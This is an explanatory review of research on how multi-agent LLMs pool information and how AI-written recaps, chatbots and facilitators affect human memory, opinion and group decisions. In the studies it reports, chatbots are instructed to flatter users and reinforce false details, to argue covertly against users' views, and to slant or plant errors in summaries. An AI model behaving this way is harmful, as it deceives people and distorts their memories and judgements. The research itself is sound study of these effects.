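In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that test whether groups of AI agents can pool what they know. They wrote three by hand, adapted five from experiments with people, and kept 57 of another 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. In those 57, before any discussion, agents with all the facts chose correctly at least 80 percent of the time, while agents with only their own share of the facts did so at most 20 percent of the time.

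In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader knows one more fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

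Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were correct 30.1 percent of the time after discussion. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, but *PACE* (2026) found a similar gap with two small models. These scored 93 and 100 percent with all the evidence, but 18 and 0 percent when they debated with divided evidence.

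The agents' main problem was that they didn't mention their private facts. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 3.7 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues made every agent's first message include everything it knew, accuracy rose to 92.6 percent. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised accuracy only to 24.1 percent, since a summary cannot supply a fact that nobody has mentioned. The summaries helped Gemini 2.5 Flash agents much more, raising their accuracy from 17.3 to 71.3 percent. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a mix of AI summaries, nudges and counter-arguments can also improve accuracy in live groups of people.

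Li and colleagues also gave the three handwritten tasks to 96 people in groups of four. When the facts were divided among group members, 12.5 percent of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5 percent did after a 15-minute chat. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8 to 23.3 percent on the same tasks. But when given all the facts, the agents did better than the people, at 73.3 against 60.4 percent.

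### Changing who knows what

In HiddenBench, the shared facts always favour a wrong option, so any rule that discards shared facts will score well on it. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scripted the discussions so that every fact came out, then had a model choose an option using only a short record. The model chose correctly about 88 percent of the time with a record of the rarest facts, and 22 to 26 percent of the time with a record of the facts mentioned first. With a record of only the shared facts, it chose correctly about 5 percent of the time, far less often than with no record.

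Imel and colleagues next built CrossProfile, a benchmark that adds cases in which the private facts mislead. It has 60 templates, five in each of 12 fields such as bus routes, clinic sites and library renovations. Each template has three options and twelve facts. Five facts support the right option, either by favouring it or by counting against its main rival. Three "decoy" facts are also true but support the rival. The other four are irrelevant to the stated criteria. Imel and colleagues made each of these three groups of facts either shared by all four agents or private to individual agents, without changing their wording. That gives eight versions of each template and 480 tasks in total.

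In one template, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repairs. The right choice is Ostrava Clinical, which made the lowest bid and sends engineers within four hours. Its rival, Hallum Diagnostics, took nine days to answer urgent callouts. The fact that Hallum has passed every safety inspection is a decoy, because it favours the wrong supplier. A design magazine's criticism of Ostrava's logo is irrelevant.

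The discussions were again scripted, and the records had about 60 percent of the space needed to list all twelve facts with every agent's name attached. Four of the rules copied facts word for word until the space ran out. One of these, relevance first, used a model to pick out the facts about the stated criteria and gave those priority. For comparison, a model wrote an ordinary summary, with instructions to keep every distinct piece of evidence. The table gives the percentage of right choices for Qwen, then Llama. The irrelevant facts are private in the two right-hand columns.

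| Record | All 480 tasks | Support private, decoys shared | Support shared, decoys private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 64.0 / 63.0 | 96.7 / 97.2 | 22.2 / 18.3 |
| First mentioned | 61.0 / 61.5 | 26.1 / 31.1 | 96.1 / 95.6 |
| Random | 64.5 / 63.4 | 53.9 / 62.2 | 76.1 / 72.2 |
| Relevance first | 72.6 / 74.6 | 74.4 / 77.2 | 67.2 / 78.3 |
| Written summary | 72.0 / 58.7 | 56.1 / 50.6 | 91.1 / 71.1 |
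| All twelve facts | 73.1 / 72.6 | 54.4 / 55.6 | 91.1 / 85.0 |
| No record | 42.2 / 30.6 | 42.2 / 30.6 | 42.2 / 30.6 |

Keeping the rarest facts sometimes works better than keeping those mentioned first and sometimes worse, much as in the library example. On average, keeping the rarest is no better than picking at random. The written summary, which is the record most like a real recap, led to far fewer right choices when the supporting facts were private, although each version of a template contained the same facts.

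Imel and colleagues also tested two larger models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on all the templates and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on half of them, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Again, whether the rarest-first rule beat random selection depended heavily on who held the decoys. A stronger reader probably can't do much about this because it cannot restore a missing fact, though it might detect that the record is thin and request more information.

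### Why relevance is not enough

Of the space-limited rules, keeping the most relevant facts first had the best average result. But in the classic hidden profile, where the supporting facts are private and the decoys are shared, it did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping the rarest facts. This is because decoys can be relevant too. A hospital should consider Hallum's safety record, for example, so a relevance filter keeps it and drops only things like the logo.

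Better filtering for relevance doesn't help. When Imel and colleagues replaced the model's judgements of relevance with perfect labels, the loss was still 23 to 31 points. Labels that marked only the useful facts would have solved the problem, but only someone who already knew the answer could have assigned them. The two small models' filters also missed relevant criticisms of an option more often than relevant praise.

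The contents of the records explain the loss. In the classic case, Qwen's rarest-first records contained on average 5.0 supporting facts, almost no decoys and 4.0 irrelevant facts. Its relevance-first records contained 4.4 supporting facts, 1.9 decoys and 2.2 irrelevant facts. The relevance filter had replaced some harmless, irrelevant facts with evidence for the wrong supplier, which cut the right supplier's lead from 5.0 facts to 2.5.

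This lead predicts the reader's choice very well. Across the four copying rules, the two small models chose correctly 10 to 14 percent of the time when the right option was two facts behind in the record, about 76 percent when it was two ahead, and 96 percent when it was at least four ahead. Once Imel and colleagues accounted for the lead and for how favourable the irrelevant facts sounded, the copying rule made no detectable difference. A writer who doesn't know the right option can try to keep the evidence for each option in proportion, but a four-line record can't match a five-to-three balance exactly and has to split it 3–1 or 2–2.

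These results depend on an answer key that gives each relevant fact one point. The models were told to weigh the criteria equally, but not that facts would be scored this way. A reader who thinks Ostrava's one failed leakage test matters more than its low price would be marked wrong, perhaps unfairly. Counting facts also fails when they matter only in combination. In the evacuation task, the truck and the fire close the tunnel only together, so a record that keeps just one of them loses more than half the evidence.

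A record that saves space by keeping each member's conclusion and leaving out the facts can lead a group to the wrong decision, as Chu and Shen (2026) show in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both connectors are equally common, each agent can only put the chance of a match at 50 percent, and combining the two estimates still gives 50 percent. If the agents share the connector types, they can tell whether the two match. On 60 tasks of this kind, with several specifications to match, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, while passing on the specifications gave all 60.

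Another experiment measured how much it helps to know the question in advance. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries, and a second agent needed one of them. When the first agent had to send what it could without knowing which entry mattered, the second answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the second agent asked for the entry first, it got all 100 right. A more compact format removed the disadvantage of not knowing, because the whole table then fitted in the message. Whoever writes the library's recap in March has the harder task of guessing what the team will ask in April.

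### How many names stand beside a fact

In the bottom half of the CrossProfile table, the record contains all twelve facts and the right option always leads by two. Yet Qwen chose correctly 91 percent of the time when the supporting facts were shared and the decoys private, and only 54 percent when the supporting facts were private and the decoys shared.

Each line in the record began with labels naming the agents that had stated the fact, so a shared fact had four labels and a private fact had one. Imel and colleagues removed the labels and kept the lines in the same order. In the classic case, correct choices rose by 14 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 24 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which went from 73 to 97 percent. Shuffling the labels among the facts raised the two small models' accuracy by 13 points. The models had evidently given more weight to facts with more labels. This resembles the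 common-knowledge effect, except that it arises after the discussion, from the way the record presents the facts.

It can be reasonable to give weight to how many people report a fact. If four people had each inspected the annexe's wiring, their agreement would be good evidence. When the shared facts were the useful ones, removing the labels made Qwen about 11 points less accurate. In CrossProfile, however, the researchers gave the same fact to all four agents, so the extra names were no evidence for it. A library record would therefore do better to name only the person who found something out, not everybody who repeated it.

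People respond to confirmation too, but more selectively. *Social validation in group decision making* (Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 231 students read about two job candidates, chose one, and then read the minutes of an invented discussion. In some versions, the other members confirmed a fact, and in others they said it was new to them. The preferred candidate's lead shrank by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale when the members confirmed new facts that went against the student's choice, but grew by 2.1 points when they did not confirm them. Confirming facts that favoured the student's choice had no detectable effect, probably because people accept welcome facts without much checking.

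In a hidden profile, the private facts mostly contradict people's first choice, and nobody else can confirm them. A list of names could therefore make human readers discount the facts they most need, although the students read dialogue, not labels. But a written record may give a private fact some of the credibility it lacks when colleagues can't confirm it. In an experiment by Craig Parks and Rebecca Cowlin (1996), cited by Mojzisch and colleagues, private facts had more influence on groups that could request written records during their discussion.

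### When the transcript is worse than nothing

A team might prefer to keep the whole transcript to avoid the problems caused by selecting what to record. Imel and colleagues tested this with unscripted discussions of the HiddenBench tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| What the model read | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 22.1 | 33.8 | 25.6 |
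| Nothing | 33.8 | 36.9 | 35.9 |
| All the facts | 70.3 | 61.5 | 89.7 |

Most of the tasks have three options, so a model with no notes is more or less guessing, and right about a third of the time. The transcripts were mostly shared facts, which in HiddenBench favour a wrong option, and a model that read them was right less often than one with no notes. For Llama the difference is too small to mean much. A longer record could not have helped, because the agents had hardly mentioned the private facts. DeepSeek's agents stated only 1.7 percent of them in full.

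That percentage probably understates what the agents shared, since the program that counted the facts looked for matching wording and would miss a paraphrase. The agents also had only two rounds of messages and were told to keep each one to a sentence or two, so they had little room for evidence, and a real meeting would probably bring out more. Asking the agents to state their observations before recommending anything raised Llama's accuracy with the full transcript by 25 points, but made no detectable difference for Qwen. With more evidence in Llama's discussions, the choice of rule mattered again. Records of the rarest facts led to the right choice 57 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for records of the facts mentioned first.

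### People who read all the facts

No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of people given short records that keep different facts from the same discussion. The nearest evidence comes from people who read all the facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, had students choose among three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was chosen by 87 percent of those who read a single list of all the facts, and by 78 percent of those who read lists from three colleagues, in which the shared facts appeared repeatedly. With only 15 and 18 people in the two groups, the difference could easily be chance, but the repetition didn't mislead most of the second group.

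An early preference harmed decisions far more. When students chose a candidate from one list before seeing the other two, only 25 percent ended up choosing the best candidate. In real groups of three, where each member started with one list, 1 group in 15 chose the best candidate. The models in CrossProfile had no preference before reading the record, so their results apply better to a newcomer than to Ruth, who has preferred the bank for a month.

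Working through the facts seems to help readers like Ruth. In *Listing and structuring of discussion content*, Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2009) found that people were more likely to identify the best option when they listed and organised all the information about each one. Sorting the facts further, into good and bad or new and familiar, made no difference. Ruth might therefore do better to list the facts about each building herself than to reread the recap, as long as the recap contains the facts she needs.

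## Does reading AI-written text change what people remember and believe?

Ruth already preferred the bank when she opened the recap in April. A colleague who has no firm view, or who barely remembers the meeting, may form an opinion or a memory of it from the recap. Psychologists described several ways this can happen long before AI systems wrote minutes, mostly by studying people who worked alone.

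### Four ways a text can change a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a figure or judgement they saw first. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen the number 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and people who had seen 65 gave 45 percent. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. If Paul guesses in the March meeting that refitting the annexe would cost £40,000 and the figure goes into the recap, later estimates will probably stay near it, even if readers know he was guessing.

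Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task that involved watching a set of gauges. Some students had an automated aid that announced most events but missed a few. These students noticed only 59 percent of the events that the aid missed, while students without an aid noticed 97 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although reliable gauges contradicted it. Readers of minutes can make both mistakes. They may accept a false line, or assume that nobody raised a problem because the minutes don't mention one.

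People can also remember a detail but lose track of where they got it, which psychologists call source confusion. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson (1989) showed people a picture of an office, then had them read a description that mentioned objects missing from the picture. When a test asked only whether an object had been in the picture, readers often said yes to objects they had only read about. When the test asked whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, this error disappeared. The readers still had the source information but had not used it. Asking "Who told us that?" in a meeting may therefore help, at least while somebody still remembers.

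Repetition makes a statement more believable too. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements came up in every session, and students believed these more each time, whether or not they were true. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) later found the same effect for statements that contradicted what people already knew. In a team's records, a single remark by Ines that the annexe has a network connection might appear in the March recap, then in the April agenda, then in an AI system's answer to a question, so a reader would see it three times.

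### Leading questions from a chatbot

The first well-known test of false memories with a modern chatbot used a mock police interview. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 200 people watch a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

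One group answered the questions on an online form, and another answered them for a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot that ran on a large language model. The researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, it might praise their attention to detail and add that the camera had probably filmed the car. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test about the video, and again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported as real.

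| Before the memory test | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Questions from an agreeing AI chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4 percent is an average of 1.82 false details out of five per person, although Chan and colleagues in places describe it as a share of users. The false memories lasted the week, but the gap between the AI chatbot group and the control group narrowed from about 26 points to 16 because the control group's memories got worse. On the first day, people who had talked to the AI chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group was in its own.

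Unlike the scripted chatbot, the AI chatbot agreed with people and elaborated, so the extra false memories reflect flattery as well as false information. A recap doesn't flatter its readers, so the form, which only presented false assumptions, is a better guide to what a written record could do. On the first day, people who filled in the form had false memories at twice the control group's rate.

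### Summaries and reports with planted errors

Some of the same researchers then tested summaries in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025). Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read a news-style article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary, some discussed the article with GPT-4o, and a control group did neither. Half the summaries and half the chatbots mixed false points in with true ones.

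The misleading chatbot led to the most false memories, but the evidence on the misleading summary is less clear. The study's abstract reports that the summary increased false memories, while *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested memory straight away, when people could still compare the summary with their fresh memory of the article.

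In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The false version made readers' memory of the incident worse and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Someone who attends a meeting and reads the recap the next day is in a similar position, though Spearing's participants had only read about the incident. Asking readers to look for errors largely worked as a safeguard, as did showing them footage from an officer's body-worn camera.

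A false statement may do more harm when it explains something. In the two studies of *When Hallucinations Travel*, with 295 and 242 people, participants chose a medication after reading standard information about the options and then an AI system's reply containing false claims of varying severity. More serious falsehoods changed how people understood one of the risks and how much weight they gave to a drug's speed against how long it lasted. They also made people less sure where their information had come from, above all when the reply had invented a cause for an effect. In the second study, where people talked through their decision aloud, those who had read more serious falsehoods used them in their reasoning and relied less on the standard information. The falsehoods had smaller effects on what people later passed on to others.

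The words "so it can take the new computers" in the library's record could have the same effect, because they give the reader a reason that he or she can repeat in an argument.

In all these memory and medication experiments, researchers made the text false on purpose, and ordinary AI errors may have different effects. Planted details tend to be plausible, specific and packed closely together. An AI system's own mistakes are probably rarer in a short recap, and some are odd enough for a reader to notice. Others are harder to catch than planted details. For example, a reader is unlikely to notice that a recap has dropped the word "probably", because few people remember a month later exactly how doubtful a colleague was. The false-memory rates are therefore not estimates of the effect of a normal recap, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low.

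### Writing with a slanted assistant

In many teams, somebody edits the AI system's draft before filing it, so they work on the text as well as read it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as expected when they could accept the assistant's wording, but so did the opinions they gave in a later survey.

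Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with 2,582 people and more contested subjects, such as the death penalty. Again people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias. Warning them, before or after, did not reduce the effect. Similar suggestions had less influence when people read them as a block of text, so writing with the suggestions seems to matter. Perhaps people take what they have just written as evidence of what they think. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), people consulted a politically slanted chatbot about policy questions, and their opinions and decisions moved towards its side, even among supporters of the opposing party.

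People who write with AI also have trouble remembering which ideas and words were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas for solving problems and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did each step with a chatbot for some problems and without one for others. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. They were less accurate when they had used AI, and least accurate when they had used it for only one of the two steps. They also tended to overestimate their accuracy.

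Editing a draft is mixed work of this kind. If Ruth tidies the AI system's recap in March, by April she may believe she wrote the sentence about the network herself. She would then vouch for it to colleagues who reasonably trust her more than they trust the software.

### Accurate text with a slant

A factually accurate summary can still influence opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people in the United States read accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all the GPT-4o accounts were factually accurate. The researchers let GPT-4o use its normal framing for some accounts and told it to write others from a liberal or conservative point of view. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such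 as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

People who read the Wikipedia accounts averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for the normal AI accounts, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones. The normal accounts are the most relevant because nobody had asked for a slant. Their effect was small, a tenth of a point, and when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they could not distinguish it from chance in any group. Wikipedia also isn't a perfectly neutral baseline. Still, the Wikipedia and normal AI accounts were both accurate and covered the same events, and their readers came away with slightly different opinions about strikes on average.

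Alessa and colleagues found that AI summaries often changed the tone of product reviews. The published version of their work, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports a later test of the effect on human readers. Seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 52.3 percent said they would buy the product after reading an original review with a positive conclusion, compared with 83.7 percent after reading a summary of one. The statement in the paper's abstract that summary readers were "32% more likely" to buy therefore refers to a gap in percentage points.

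This effect is huge, and probably larger than a typical summary would produce. The study used reviews chosen for their very positive or very negative conclusions, the sample was small, and participants didn't spend any money. But the mechanism seems plausible. When a long review lists complaints but ends positively, the positive ending can take up a much larger share of the summary than it did of the review.

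### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

The experiments so far showed people a text and asked them about its subject soon afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people encounter slanted text while doing something else. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

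In the stealth group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

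The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. From these results, Velez and colleagues also estimated that the covert arguments would change a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and that the open conversation would change it by 21 points.

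Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity does not explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

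In another test, run in the third week before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had similar instructions to present social media favourably, and for others it gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a restrained slant did affect opinion when people had come to discuss that subject.

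| What people read or discussed | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert arguments in passing, over eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| Normal AI accounts of two events (Shu and colleagues) | 0.14 |
| Slanted chat on an assigned subject (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 |
| Deliberately liberal accounts of two events (Shu and colleagues) | 0.28 |
| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 |

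The subjects and questions differ, so only the rough order of the effects is informative. Timing also contributes to that order, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument within a day of that survey, the effect was about 0.10, though Velez and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as causal.

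The effect of slanted text in a team record probably depends largely on why people open it. An unflattering aside about the annexe in minutes about staff holidays is unlikely to change many minds. But the library team opens the March recap to choose a building, so everyone who reads it meets whatever slant it has on the very question they are about to answer. This is much closer to reading Shu's accounts or discussing an assigned subject than to seeing occasional asides over eight weeks. It is less like the open conversation, in which a chatbot could answer each objection, so 21 points would be a poor estimate of a recap's effect.

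Velez and colleagues also measured opinions on a public policy, which people can form from their own values and other reading. The library team's only source of information about the network is the recap, so a small effect on political opinion is weak evidence that false facts in the recap would also have a small effect. We also can't learn much about repetition from the experiment, because even the people with the most openings had fewer than two persuasive conversations on average, while a line in a record can come up every week.

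### Which version readers trust

A reader who distrusts a recap can check the transcript, so whether these influences take effect depends partly on trust. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts (short summaries of research papers) to 69 readers with training in statistics, computing or machine learning. Each abstract had three versions: one written by the paper's own authors before the release of ChatGPT, one written by a small AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, from the text of the paper, and one produced by the same model by editing the human version.

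About half the readers had to guess how each abstract was written. They were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected from random guessing. They identified only 3 of the 33 AI-written abstracts and took 20 for entirely human work. One reader praised an AI-written abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher", while another blamed AI for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human one.

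The other readers knew how each version was produced, and 55 percent of them preferred the AI-edited one when they saw all three side by side. Readers who did not know had no clear preference, although they were comparing the same kinds of text. Informed readers seem to have liked the idea of a human author with an AI editor at least as much as the editing itself. Labelling the library's recap "drafted by AI, checked by Ruth" might win trust in the same way, regardless of how long Ruth spent checking it.

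Akpinar and colleagues did not ask readers to check the abstracts against the papers, so the ratings measure how trustworthy an abstract seems, and an inaccurate one could score well. The results also suggest that close reading makes people more critical. Each reader rated one of the three versions on 18 questions before comparing all three, and then chose that version only 22 percent of the time, when chance would have given 33 percent. Most people read a recap without answering such questions, so they may be less critical of it.

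### From one reader to a group

A group can be much more or much less accurate than its members, and the experiments on single readers do not show which to expect. Suppose three colleagues each have a 36.4 percent chance of remembering a false detail, as in Chan's AI chatbot condition, and their errors are independent. If anyone who remembers correctly can always convince the other two, the group is wrong only when all three are mistaken, about 5 percent of the time (0.364³). If the majority wins, the group is wrong 30 percent of the time. If anyone with a vivid false memory can convince the others, it is wrong 74 percent of the time (1 − 0.636³).

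The three members are also unlikely to err independently when they have all read the same recap. If it misleads either all of them or none of them, they never disagree, so the group is wrong 36.4 percent of the time regardless of how it settles disagreements.

Discussing the text also changes how it influences people. In April, Tomasz might read the line about the network aloud, and Paul might repeat it while discussing sockets. Ruth would then have encountered the statement three times, twice from colleagues, and a week later she may remember it as something Paul had looked into. But a group can also ask questions that a lone reader might not think of. If Tomasz asks who checked the network, Ruth may remember Ines's doubts.

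Shifts in individual opinion do not translate directly into group decisions either. A recap that makes each reader slightly more favourable to the bank will not change the decision if all three already prefer it or are all firmly against it. But if Ruth wants the bank, Paul wants the annexe and Tomasz can't decide, the same small shift could determine where the library goes.

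## Do groups decide better when an AI writes into their discussion?

To learn whether an AI system improves group decisions, researchers have to let several people talk to one another and then decide. Much research on "human-AI teams" does not do this. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on such teams in full. In 27, the team was one person and one AI system, yet 14 of those described their results with at least one term that suits groups better, such as "teamwork" or "coordination". In one study Shi and colleagues discuss, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support, which is good evidence of how doctors use advice but not of how they work together.

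The researchers picked the 86 papers for variety, so 14 out of 27 is not a rate for the whole field. They also counted words rather than false claims, and "collaboration", which was on their list, fairly describes one person working with a machine. But anyone who collects studies by such words will mix the two kinds of evidence. AI systems that sort papers may mix them too. Given titles and any available abstracts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised at most 13 of the 23 papers in which several people worked as peers.

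Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see what the AI system wrote. This matters a lot for team records because everyone can read a line in a shared folder, while a suggestion that only one member sees leaves the rest of the team uninformed.

Three recent experiments put an AI system into live human groups and report who saw its messages. All three used hidden-profile tasks, in which the decisive facts are split among the members.

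### A chatbot with all the facts, or one member's share

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 81 student teams choose a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes. The best, Gamma, had seven good and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad. Everybody knew the same 16 of the 40 attributes, including all of Gamma's bad ones but only one of its good ones. The other 24 were private and split into three sets of eight. Students had ten minutes to memorise their facts, then up to half an hour to talk face to face. Each earned €12, plus €3 if the team chose Gamma.

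Some teams could also use a laptop to consult "Alex", a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In one condition, three students worked with a version of Alex that had information on all 40 attributes. In another, two students worked with a version that had only the attributes a third student would otherwise have had. The researchers did not tell the teams how much information Alex had.

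| Team | Number of teams | Chose Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| Three students and a chatbot with all the facts | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Two students and a chatbot with one member's facts | 28 | 8 (29%) |

A team guessing among the four candidates would be right 25 percent of the time, so only the fully informed chatbot clearly helped. It could both list the facts and recommend Gamma, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Still, the list seems to have mattered, since 18 of the 22 teams that got the complete list from Alex chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. But the teams decided for themselves what to ask, so perhaps the more careful ones were more likely both to request the list and to choose well.

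The students were talking from memory, so this version of Alex also gave them their only complete written record. An AI system could give the library team a complete record too if Ruth, Tomasz, Ines and Paul had each written down what they knew about the two buildings.

The partly informed chatbot did not improve teams' decisions, although teams with it mentioned 58 percent of the private facts, compared with 39 percent in the all-student teams and 79 percent in the teams with the fully informed chatbot. Its own facts were as misleading as any student's, so it recommended one of the three wrong candidates, and 9 of the 22 teams in this analysis followed its advice. Most teams, including all eight that chose Gamma, chose a candidate whom at least one student had preferred before the discussion.

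Zercher and colleagues think the main cause was distrust. Nobody could confirm the facts that only Alex had, so the students doubted them and went back to their own preferences. These teams questioned Alex's answers more than twice as often as teams with the fully informed version, allowing for team size. But the difference in trust was small (3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale), and the researchers measured trust after the discussion, when a confusing conversation could have lowered it. The students were also right to doubt Alex's recommendation, though they should not have neglected the true facts that came with it.

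In this comparison, the chatbot took a student's place. Two students and a chatbot did as well as three students, so "no gain" does not mean that the chatbot contributed nothing. It seems to have helped about as much as the student it replaced, although a third student did not help much in this task.

### More facts, same decisions

An AI system in a meeting often has no facts of its own and can only use what people say. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested such a system as a facilitator, which steers a discussion without taking a side. They recruited 281 groups of five decision-makers online and gave each group ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for an international sporting event.

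The task had 30 facts, ten about each city. If each good fact counts as 1, each bad one as −1 and each neutral one as 0, Eldoron gets 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and those gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five began with reason to prefer Myloria, the wrong city.

Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. A third set had a sixth participant as an untrained facilitator, and a fourth had GPT-4o as the facilitator. Both facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

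As intended, GPT-4o got groups to share more information. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, in about the same number of messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of its groups, compared with 39 percent of the groups with no facilitator. This is probably because GPT-4o called on people by name in 68 percent of its messages. Human facilitators did so in 25 percent of theirs, and their groups shared hardly more facts than groups with no facilitator.

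The decisions did not improve. The table's last column gives the share of groups that would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the points for the facts they mentioned.

| Help | Groups | Chose Eldoron | Would have chosen it by adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 31% | 60% |
| One message at the start | 71 | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 23% | 63% |

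The differences between the rows could all be due to chance. The difference between the two columns is much larger. With GPT-4o, the facts on the screen favoured Eldoron in 63 percent of groups but only 23 percent chose it, so at least 40 percent had enough facts for the right answer and picked another city. Even without help, 60 percent of groups had mentioned enough facts to get the right answer, so extra facts could not help them much and they needed to make better use of the ones they had.

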